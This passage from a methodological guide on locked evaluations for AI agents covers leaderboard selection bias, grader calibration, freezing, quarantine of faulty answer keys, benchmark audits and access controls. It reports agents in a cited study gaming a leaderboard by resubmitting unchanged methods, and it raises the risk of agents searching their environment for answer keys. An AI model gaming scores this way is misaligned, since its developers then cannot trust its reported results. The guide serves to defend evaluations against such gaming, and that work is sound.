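A company can also tune against a public leaderboard by choosing which version to enter. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions there before a release and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of 27 inflates the winner's score, as with the 50 prompts, and the company also learns from each test what voters like.

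The arena's operators disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. They replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that they published a score only for the model a company released. Votes also continue to come in after release. This last point is a good answer to the problem of luck, as long as the published score rests mainly on new votes. It does not address tuning to the voters' tastes, because new votes from similar visitors would reward that too. Readers could have judged both problems better if the leaderboard had shown the number of versions tested.

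### When AI agents do the tuning

AI agents can try far more versions than people can, so developers have to be especially careful about which results the agents see. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that would reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or excessive agreement with the user, in small open models. Chen and colleagues used different tests for different purposes.

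| Test | What the agents knew | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Names, descriptions and scores, but no test questions | The score that the agents tried to raise |
| Three capability benchmarks | The limits that a method had to respect | Rejecting methods that damaged the model |
| One held-out safety benchmark | That it existed | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Petri, in which an AI auditor invents situations and converses with the model | No results | The final test |

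The held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before training. The system froze that text, so the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result.

For all ten faults, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for the final test also did better under Petri for almost every fault and conversation length. A Claude model was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots affect the Petri results, but no one had used those results to choose a method.

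Using several safety benchmarks seems to have been important. When one team optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or tool output), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

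The capability check was weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check because a 200-prompt benchmark could not reliably distinguish such a drop from chance.

An agent can overfit a benchmark from the scores alone, as the leaderboard attack with random guesses showed. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an agent cannot overfit if it never sees the questions. They concede elsewhere that the highest of about 150 scores is biased upwards. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had tried to exploit this bias by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

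The value of the separate final test is clearest for deception. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The agents' progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought no measurable reduction in deception, although the pattern is uncertain because only four methods were audited.

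In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This time the agent was optimising against Petri itself, so the 65% is closer to a development score.

### Calibrating the grader

The grader in the disclosure test is also a language model with a prompt. The team can tune that prompt too, and a more lenient grader raises the score without any change in the agent. Suppose the grader accepts a share a of the summaries that really disclose the mistake and a share b of those that do not. If the agent's true disclosure rate is p, the expected score is

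score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

With a = 95% and b = 20%, an agent that discloses 70% of the time would score 72.5%, and one that discloses 40% of the time would score 50%. The same grader adds 2.5 points to the better agent's score and 10 to the worse one's. If the company knows a and b, it can correct for them:

p = (score − b) / (a − b)

To measure a and b, people have to label transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should not use locked transcripts for this while the grader's prompt can still change, because anyone who adjusts the rubric after reading them is partly choosing the final score. Development transcripts are also a poor choice, because the team has been tuning the agent against this grader on those scenarios, and the agent may have picked up phrases that get favorable verdicts.

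The company therefore collects ten more incident reports and generates 200 calibration scenarios from them. It uses the scenarios from five reports to improve the grader's prompt and those from the other five to measure the grader's error rates, a and b, once the prompt is final. If it used the same scenarios for both, the measured error rates would be too low, just as a tuned agent's score is too high. The company should also run several agents on these scenarios, including one instructed to be evasive, to get enough transcripts without disclosure. With only 30 such transcripts and b = 20%, the standard error of b would be 7 percentage points.

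Huang and Singh's comparison of a modified model with the original shows how much scores can depend on the grader. On a test with 75 tasks that required a tool, a fixed set of rules gave the two models 72.0% and 50.7%. Three language models then graded the same answers, with the source of each answer hidden, and their majority vote gave 53.3% and 34.7%. The difference between the two models hardly changed, but both scores fell by more than 15 points. No humans labelled the answers, so it isn't clear which grading method was more accurate. A company could accept this uncertainty if it only wants to know which of two agents is better, but not if it requires a disclosure rate of at least 70%.

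The grader may also favour answers from its own model. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks, competed as one of the builders and graded the newly built agents. Comparing its grades with human labels for several builders' work would show whether it scored its own work more leniently.

### What the freeze covers

Once the agent and the grader are ready, the custodian records the state of everything that could affect the result, and nobody may change any of those things after that.

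| Item | What the custodian records |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, a hash of the weights if they are available, and the sampling settings |
| Agent | A hash of the prompts, examples, tool descriptions and code |
| Environment | A hash of the software and the files present at the start |
| Limits | Attempts, time and amount of text allowed for each scenario |
| Grader | The model version, a hash of the prompt, and the measured error rates |
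| Locked set | A hash of the scenarios and answer keys |
| Analysis | A hash of the written plan and of the program that calculates the result |

Small omissions from this list can matter a lot. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking prompt additions that would lower a model's score. A prompt with a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The number of attempts matters too. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues let a model try up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. This did about as well as the most elaborate agents they compared it with.

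The custodian can compare hashes just before the run to confirm that the files are the ones the team froze. In *AgentSWE*, the evaluation software similarly checks the delivered agent and its software environment.

Publishing the hash of the locked set also lets outsiders confirm later that nobody replaced a scenario. The custodian should add a long secret string to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone could guess the file's contents and confirm the guess by computing the same hash. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) publishes a similar commitment, which allows a third party to audit its held-out data without seeing it.

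A hosted model is harder to freeze, because the company that runs it can change it without the custodian's knowledge. The custodian can run the same 50 development scenarios just before and just after the final run. A large shift in the results would reveal a change to the model, though a small change would go unnoticed.

### The analysis plan

The plan includes the main measure, how to calculate its uncertainty, how to treat missing or unreadable answers, which subgroups to report and the company's release threshold, if it has one. Deciding these later would let the team choose the most flattering version of the result.

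The choice of statistical test can determine whether a result counts as significant. In another of Huang and Singh's comparisons, the modified model solved five tasks that the original failed, and failed none that the original solved. A one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, gives a p-value of 0.031, while a two-sided test gives 0.0625, above the usual 5% threshold. Huang and Singh had chosen the one-sided test in advance and report both values, so readers can see how fragile the result is.

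The team should also rehearse the plan before freezing it, since a freeze preserves errors too. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores among six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs. They took the ratio, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that a ratio of about 2.25 is expected when no disparity exists, because the range of six noisy numbers is usually wider than the gap between two. Trying the analysis on simulated data without any disparity would have exposed the mistake.

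### One run and the rules for repeating it

The plan should allow one final run of one frozen system. The run may include several attempts at each scenario if the team fixes the number beforehand and reports the average. Testing more systems makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose the release threshold is 70% and the agent's true rate is 65%. After accounting for correlation within sources, the agent has about an 11% chance of passing. If the company tried three equally good versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one would pass is about 29%.

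Huang and Singh provide an example of a disciplined final run. They used 40 benchmark cases for a pilot and opened the other 160 once. Their plan required every case to be scorable, with no test software faults or unreadable answers. The modified model solved 23 cases and the original 24, and they reported this disappointing result alongside their more favourable ones.

However, one of their conditions is risky as a general rule. If an unreadable answer invalidates the whole run, a system that writes one may get a second run. The custodian needs to write separate rules for faults in the system and faults in the test before anyone sees a result.

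| Event during or after the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| A server or network fails | The custodian repeats the affected scenarios with the same frozen files, before looking at any scores |
| The agent crashes, exceeds its time limit or writes something unreadable | The scenario counts as a failure |
| The scoring program has a bug | The custodian corrects it, rescores all 400 stored transcripts and reports both results |
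| The team finds a bug in the agent | The result stands, and the repaired agent needs a new test on the reserve |

The custodian must never repeat a scenario because the agent failed it. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of passing each scenario and fails 120 out of 400. If the team blamed these failures on a technical problem and reran those scenarios, about 84 would pass, and the score would rise from 70% to 91%.

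Checking only the failures for scoring errors causes a milder form of the same bias, because corrections can then only raise the score. People are most likely to do this when a result disappoints them, a habit that blind analysis in physics was designed to prevent. The custodian should check random samples of both passes and failures, and set the size of each sample in advance.

### When the locked score is lower

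Suppose the agent passes 78% of the 600 development scenarios and 70% of the 400 locked ones. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the company divides it by its standard error. If all the scenarios were independent, the calculation would be

SE = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 600 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.0285

z = (0.78 − 0.70) / 0.0285 = 2.8

If the scenarios were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 200. But each incident report produced 20 scenarios, which makes the scores less precise. If scores from the same report have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, to 0.0485. That lowers z to 1.65, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. With a correlation of 0.3, z would be about 1.1.

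So the company can't be confident that the gap is real, but it can't rule out overfitting either, because this test would detect a true gap of eight points less than 40% of the time. It also shouldn't combine the two scores into a more precise 74.8%. Tuning has probably inflated the development score regardless of the test result, so the company reports 70%.

A real gap may also reflect harder scenarios, as with any two sets from separate generators. The company can estimate the difference in difficulty by including the agent's original, untuned prompt in the final run. *AgentSWE* similarly runs the starting agent and the improved one on the same held-out cases.

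| | Development | Locked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Tuned prompt | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Gain from tuning | 16 points | 12 points | 4 points |

In this invented result, half the gap existed before tuning, so it probably reflects harder scenarios. The other half suggests that a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the development set. These estimates are also uncertain, but less so than estimates from two unrelated groups, because both prompts are tested on the same scenarios and some of the noise cancels out. The plan has to name the original prompt as a baseline from the start, so that nobody can later present the better of the two results as the final score.

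### What to report

A reader who sees only "70% on a locked set" can't tell how well the lock worked, so the report should also give the following information.

- The number of scenarios and sources in each set, how the company assigned them, and which generator made them.
- Roughly how many versions of the agent the team scored on the development set, and what the developers could see.
- The date of the freeze, the hashes and the analysis plan.
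- Every run on the locked set, including abandoned ones, with the reason for each repeat.
- The development and locked scores for the tuned and original prompts, with uncertainty that takes shared sources into account.
- The grader's error rates, how many transcripts people labelled, and whether the company corrected the score for these errors.
- Scenarios left out of the score, and the results before and after any correction to the scoring.
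- Analyses that someone thought of only after seeing the results, labelled as such.

Outsiders can check some of these items, for example by comparing hashes once the company publishes the files, but they can't check that the company has listed every run. A team that holds its own locked set could test 27 versions in private and report one, and all the published hashes would still match. The log of runs is therefore much more convincing if the custodian works outside the company and the scenarios never leave their control.

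## Quarantine, wrong answer keys and retirement

A locked scenario may be faulty even when hashes prove that nobody has altered the set since the freeze. A reviewer may notice a wrong answer key, or an employee may find a development scenario that closely resembles a locked one. If the custodian deletes every scenario that somebody doubts, people can change the test by complaining, but if the custodian keeps them all, known faults stay in the score. Quarantine avoids both problems by leaving a doubted scenario out of the score while someone investigates, provided the custodian wrote the rules for entering and leaving quarantine before the doubt arose.

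| Reason for entry | What the custodian finds out | If the doubt was unfounded | If it was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected near-duplicate | Whether a development scenario tests the same mistake and the same fact | Back to the locked set | Development |
| Logged exposure | Whether someone without permission, or a model, really received the text | Back to the locked set | Development or retirement |
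| Disputed answer key | Whether independent reviewers arrive at the same key | Back to the locked set | Back with a corrected key, or retirement if no key is defensible |
| Broken environment | Whether a scripted solution can pass | Back to the locked set | Back after a repair, or retirement |

The custodian records the date, the reason and who raised the doubt, and sets a deadline for settling it. Without a deadline, awkward scenarios can stay in quarantine indefinitely. If nobody settles the doubt by the deadline, the scenario is retired and never used for tuning or scoring again.

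A scenario with a wrong answer key can return to the locked set once people outside the development team have corrected it, because the fault revealed nothing to the developers. A confirmed exposure can't be undone. Developers can't forget an incident they have seen, and what a model has learned from a leaked file is hard to remove even after the file is deleted. The tests for contamination are also too weak to show that the model learned nothing. An exposed scenario therefore never returns to the locked set, and the other scenarios from the same incident report go into quarantine with it.

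Results from before a scenario was exposed may still be valid. If someone posts a scenario on a forum in August, the post can't have influenced a model whose weights the company fixed in June, so the June score stands unless the agent could search the web. The next model may have trained on the post. Applying the rule strictly would also mean retiring all 400 locked scenarios after one run on a hosted model, because their text has then passed through another company's servers. Few evaluators could replace the whole set after every run, so they have to replace scenarios gradually.

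### Reviewers who don't know the results

Removing scenarios after checking only the failures inflates the score, just as correcting scoring errors only among the failures does. Suppose the agent passes 280 of the 400 locked scenarios, or 70%, and the team finds 24 debatable answer keys among the 120 failures. If the custodian removes those 24 scenarios, the score rises to 280/376, or 74.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If a share q of the scenarios is removed and all of them are failures, the score is multiplied by 1/(1 − q).

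Reviewers can introduce the same bias without meaning to. Someone who knows that the company's agent failed a scenario and a rival's passed it will read the answer key differently. The custodian should therefore give reviewers the scenario and the key without results, and mix in some scenarios that nobody has questioned.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve language models on medical questions, describes an audit of this kind. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received 612 questions from three groups in shuffled order, without group labels or any model's answers. It answered each question before rating the published key. A second reviewer was instructed to defend the key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected it.

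| Group of questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed the question | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models got it right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Auditing only the questions that every model missed would have given a fault rate of 61%. A check of 60 easy questions found no faults, which doesn't prove that all the easy questions are sound but makes a fault rate above about 5% unlikely. Of the 125 questions flagged as faulty, 22 had a clearly wrong key, 3 had an outdated key, 37 had a second answer that was just as good, and 63 were ambiguous. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

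Hiding the results makes a bad key harder to spot, because reviewers often find one by seeing a good answer that the grader rejected. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the reviewing engineers first formed a judgment from the task, its tests and the reference solution, and only then looked at what models had done. A custodian can use the same order, and should have reviewers write down their first judgment so that any later change is visible.

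Wrong answer keys are easier to find before the set is locked. For the medical and legal tests in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a second expert answered every question without seeing the author's answer, and a third settled disagreements.

### A score with 24 scenarios missing

Suppose instead that the custodian quarantines 24 of the 400 locked scenarios for various reasons, and that the agent passes 266 of the other 376. The score on those is 266/376, or 70.7%. Using it for the whole set assumes that the agent would have done about equally well on the missing 24. That may be wrong in either direction, since disputed keys often belong to hard scenarios, while near-duplicates of development scenarios tend to be easy for a tuned agent. The company can avoid the assumption by reporting two bounds:

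lowest possible score = 266 / 400 = 66.5% (the agent fails all 24)

highest possible score = (266 + 24) / 400 = 72.5% (the agent passes all 24)

The distance between the bounds always equals the quarantined share, here 24/400, or 6 points.

The company's release threshold of 70% lies between them. Over all 400 scenarios, the agent would reach the threshold only by passing at least 14 of the missing 24. A reader couldn't tell this from the 70.7% score alone. If the lower bound had been above 70%, the dispute over the 24 scenarios wouldn't have affected the release. The analysis plan should state in advance whether the threshold applies to the score or to the lower bound, which is the more cautious choice.

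Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.1 between scenarios from the same source, the 95% interval around the lower bound starts at about 59%, and the interval around the upper bound ends at about 80%. If the doubt was about an answer key, the custodian can narrow the bounds after the run by settling the key and regrading the stored transcripts.

### How common faulty keys are

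Four audits published in 2026 found faults in well-known benchmarks. Their rates are hard to compare because the auditors chose questions in different ways.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined closely | Faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 138 of 500 tasks, which one model had not solved consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
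| FrontierMath (mathematics) | The whole set of 350 problems, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69 of 5,406 questions, on which twelve models agreed on another answer | 63 | At least 1.2% |

In each SWE-bench Verified task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. Three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used a different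 name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is at least that, since the audit left out 362 tasks.

Faulty answer keys can also reward contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that hadn't seen those notes would probably have failed. A pass on a scenario with a faulty key is therefore a reason to look for a leak, and another reason to keep retired scenarios on file.

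OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Both counts may also have missed some broken tasks, because the 445 unflagged tasks received no close review.

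Models can pass broken tasks, so fixing a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the engineers' count, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks, depending on the review, so models probably also guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

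FrontierMath shows that experts and secrecy don't guarantee correct answer keys. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, nearly all of which are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch would hold back updated scores until after a human review. The second version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This matches the medical audit, so bad keys matter most to someone who relies on the score itself, such as a company with a release threshold.

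### Models as auditors

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, has a longer history of corrections. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, an expert review that found errors including wrong letters in the answer key and questions without the necessary context. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports one wrong key that gives the destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor (one that comes from living things) in population growth. The right answer was a sudden fall in the animals available as food.

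In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to look for more wrong answer keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 questions. In 69 cases, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the other 35 and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases.

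Unanimous disagreement was thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most wrong keys. It would have caught only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the 5,406 questions. On the other 51, at least one model gave the original key or the models chose different answers.

Agreement is less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in several medical question sets. When all eight agreed, their answer conflicted with the key in 13% to 22% of cases on three of the sets, and in 79% on a very difficult one. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it is unlikely that most are. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed some questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The audit confirmed a fault in 59 of the 94 and found none that survived review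 in the other 35.

Models agree partly because they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better and found an average correlation of 0.44 between their errors on one benchmark. The design-effect formula used earlier for scenarios from a shared source gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9, so six such judges provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

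Models are useful as a first screen. In *VADE* (2026), two models checked 50 finance tasks that experts had also reviewed. Both found all five problems that the experts had found, but one flagged 14 tasks in total and the other 12. The company can have a model look for suspicious answer keys and quarantine the scenarios it flags, as long as people decide which ones leave quarantine. It should run this screen before freezing the set and use a model whose provider won't keep the text.

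### One contaminated model on a leaderboard

An exposure may affect only one system. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, runs a benchmark called CursorBench, whose tasks Epoch AI describes as deliberately ambiguous and taken from real sessions in the editor. In 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its code had accidentally entered the training data, giving the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear, left the benchmark out of that announcement and removed the data for future models.

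But Cursor kept the score on its public leaderboard, with an asterisk and the same warning. Grok 4.5 ranked seventh with 66.7%. The chart caption on another launch page, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, also lists CursorBench among the model's results.

Publishing a score with a warning is more open than leaving an unexplained gap, and the other models' results on the same tasks remain usable. But readers can't tell from a warning how much to subtract. On the leaderboard, Grok 4.5 has the same score as one setting of Claude Opus 5 at less than half the cost per task, which is the comparison a customer would make. The bounds from the disclosure example don't help, because outsiders can't tell which tasks the snapshot affected. Cursor could have disclosed the score in a note and left it out of the ranking.

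A later, harder version of the test, CursorBench 4.0, could have given a rough estimate of the advantage, but Cursor's published leaderboard for it has no entry for Grok 4.5. Opus 5 scored 44.7% on version 4.0 in that same setting. If Grok 4.5's score had fallen much further than Opus 5's, the leak would have been a likely reason, although the old code might have helped with the new tasks too.

### Replacing scenarios and linking scores

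Examination boards have dealt with spoiled questions for much longer. If a question has no right answer, they typically give every candidate the mark or drop the question for everyone. Applied to the 24 quarantined scenarios, the first method would give the agent 72.5% and the second 70.7%. Both treat candidates alike, and a board can move the pass mark afterwards if the paper has become easier. A company that promised a fixed threshold can't do that, so it needs the lower bound as well. If a paper leaks before the exam, a board can switch to a spare one, as the custodian does with the reserve.

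The company can also replace scenarios before anything goes wrong. It might retire five of its 20 locked sources each year and bring in five from the reserve, whose ten sources would last two years. Retired scenarios can go to the development set, but their whole source family has to go with them.

Every replacement makes new scores slightly less comparable with old ones, so the test needs version numbers. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, uses three-part version numbers.

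| Part that changes | Example of a change | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, different prompts, more time or memory | Rerun the agents |
| Second | A less strict grader | Regrade the stored attempts |
| Third | Better documentation | Keep the results |

Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and dropped eight: two because their solutions were public, two because they had unresolved faults, two because models refused them, and two because every current model solved them in all five attempts. The last four removals depended on how models performed, so making them after a final run would bias the scores. Making them between versions is acceptable because all agents then run on the new set. However, the new scores describe a different mix of tasks, and leaving out refused tasks may favour models that refuse a lot.

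Readers can be misled if they ignore a benchmark's version number. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the same model, at the same effort setting, scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 and 48.6% on 4.1. On the 4.0 leaderboard, the higher score would have moved it from 20th place to 14th.

To compare scores across versions, boards often put some of the same questions in both papers and use the results on these to estimate which paper was harder. Reused scenarios are less suitable for this in AI testing because they have had the longest time to leak. But a custodian can do something that a board can't, which is to have last year's candidates sit this year's paper. They run several old agents on the new version and calculate

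linked score = new score + average of (old score − new score) over the agents that took both

On Cursor's leaderboards, 26 combinations of model and effort setting appear under both version 3.2 and version 4.0. They scored 25 points lower on version 4.0 on average, so a model with 45% on that version would get a linked score of about 70% on version 3.2. But the drops ranged from 21 to 29 points, so the linked score could easily be off by four points in either direction. That is too imprecise to decide whether an agent meets a 70% threshold, so the company should apply its threshold to one version only. Linking also becomes impossible once model companies withdraw the old models.

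A whole test may need to be retired. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to its apparent ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores in standard errors, so the index is 1 when there is no gap. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed saturation. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against locking.

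The index depends heavily on how one counts questions. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root in the standard error. For 400 scenarios and scores of 95% and 93%, this gives an index of 0.93, which they class as very high. Using the full 400 would give 0.24, which they class as low. They found that the choice barely affected the order of the 60 benchmarks but moved most of them into a different class, so a fixed cut-off would be a poor rule for retirement.

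Saturation matters less to the company in the example. If every agent disclosed its mistakes 99% of the time, the company could no longer use the test to rank the agents, but would still need it to detect when a later version started hiding mistakes again.

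## Who may see scenarios, keys and results

The quarantine rules depend on the custodian knowing who has seen each scenario. If a locked incident turns up in a developer's notes, the custodian has to find out how it got there. That is much easier if only three people have ever had permission to open the file.

### Five roles and six kinds of material

The transcripts, verdicts and scores in this table come from the locked set. A verdict is a pass or fail on a single scenario.

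| Role | Development scenarios | Locked prompts | Locked keys | Transcripts | Verdicts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of locked scenarios | Not while writing | Own, until handover | Own, until handover | No | No | After the final run |
| Prompt developer | Yes | No | No | No | No | After the final run |
| Grader developer | Yes | No | No | No | No | After the final run |
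| Custodian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor | Yes | Random sample | Random sample | Random sample | Yes | Yes |

Everyone on the project may read the development set except scenario authors. Authors who read it might write near-duplicates, as a generator might when given development scenarios as examples. After handover, the custodian removes the author's access and asks the author to delete any copies, since a file on a laptop could be lost. Authors don't receive transcripts or verdicts either, because an author who knows where the agent fails can aim the next batch of scenarios at its weaknesses or away from them.

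A prompt developer who saw the locked prompts could tune the agent to them, and one who saw the keys could learn which phrases count as disclosure. A transcript reveals the prompt and the contents of the mailbox along with the agent's mistakes. Individual verdicts contain no text, but they allow much closer fitting than an overall score because 400 verdicts have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, while a count of passes out of 400 has only 401 possible values. The developer must not see even the overall score until after the final run, because they could change the agent in response.

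The grader developer uses the calibration scenarios rather than the locked ones, because a developer who fitted the rubric to locked material would be partly choosing the final score. Even from the verdicts alone, the developer could learn which rubric changes raise the score.

The custodian sees everything, so they may not edit the agent or the grader. The auditor has to check keys and transcripts, but each extra reader is another possible leak. Checking a random sample is usually enough. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, a random sample of 40 would contain none of the wrong ones only about 1.5% of the time. The auditor should draw the sample, since a custodian could pick the tidiest scenarios.

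The public sees none of the locked material but needs to know what the test measures. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. They would publish all of the design, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They would keep the content private, including the method of combining results into one score. The company should publish that method, because readers need it to judge whether the agent met the release threshold.

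### When one person has two roles

Two people can cover most of these roles. One writes the locked scenarios and acts as custodian, since both jobs require reading them. The other develops the agent's prompt and the grader. The developer could make the grader too lenient without noticing, so someone else should label the calibration transcripts. Neither of the two can be the outside auditor, but a colleague from another department could spend a day checking a sample.

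Combining the roles of prompt developer and custodian does the most damage, because nobody can write a prompt as if they had never read the test. A person working alone can avoid this by freezing the agent and the grader before collecting incident reports and generating the locked scenarios, so that nothing they read can influence the agent. They could still favour incidents that they expect the agent to handle well. A selection rule fixed before the freeze, such as taking the next 20 reports that reach the company, removes most of that choice. The method works only once per set, because afterwards this person has read every scenario. The report should state that one person held both roles.

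### Storage, keys and debugging

Benchmark developers used to publish test files as ordinary text, which any program collecting training data could copy. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues asked developers to encrypt public test files and license them under terms that forbid redistribution. People can still obtain the decryption key, so encryption protects against automated copying but not against a person who wants to cheat. Jacovi and colleagues also advised against using questions that appear on the web with their answers, and urged evaluators not to test a closed model unless its owner offered a way to keep the test data out of training.

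A locked set needs stricter encryption, with a key that only the custodian has. A second person outside the development team should keep a sealed copy of the key in case the custodian falls ill or leaves. The custodian also needs a separate storage account that the developers' passwords don't open. The separate account matters more now that developers work with coding agents, which can often read every file the developer can. Drafts need the same care. For example, the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems were told not to discuss them by email or use two popular online editors.

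The prompts and the answer keys should be in separate encrypted files, because the agent needs only the prompts. A run then has five steps.

1. The custodian decrypts the prompts on a machine that contains the frozen agent and no keys.
2. The agent works through the scenarios, and the machine saves the transcripts.
3. The custodian shuts the agent down and copies the transcripts to a second machine.
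4. The second machine loads the keys and the frozen grader, and writes the verdicts.
5. The custodian deletes the decrypted files from both machines.

An agent that searches its surroundings during step 2 can't find the keys, because they aren't there.

The storage system should automatically log who opened which file, when and for what purpose, because people forget to write such entries themselves. Someone other than the custodian should review the log. The log can show which scenarios a person might have copied, which is enough to decide what to quarantine, although it can't show what happened to a file after someone copied it.

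People most often want to look at locked transcripts because of software faults. Many of these faults will appear in a rehearsal on harmless material. Dingeto and Leeney, for instance, run two simple scenarios before every experiment, in which an agent sends an email and a Slack message. The company can use the following rules for faults that appear only during the locked run.

- The developer receives the number of the scenario, the component that failed, an error code and the running time. The report includes no free text, because error messages often quote the input that caused them.
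- The developer tries to reproduce the fault on development scenarios that use the same tools.
- If that fails, the custodian investigates with an engineer who doesn't work on the agent.
- If a developer has to read a locked transcript after all, the custodian logs an exposure and removes all 20 scenarios from that incident report. This costs 5% of the locked set.

### What a hosted model receives

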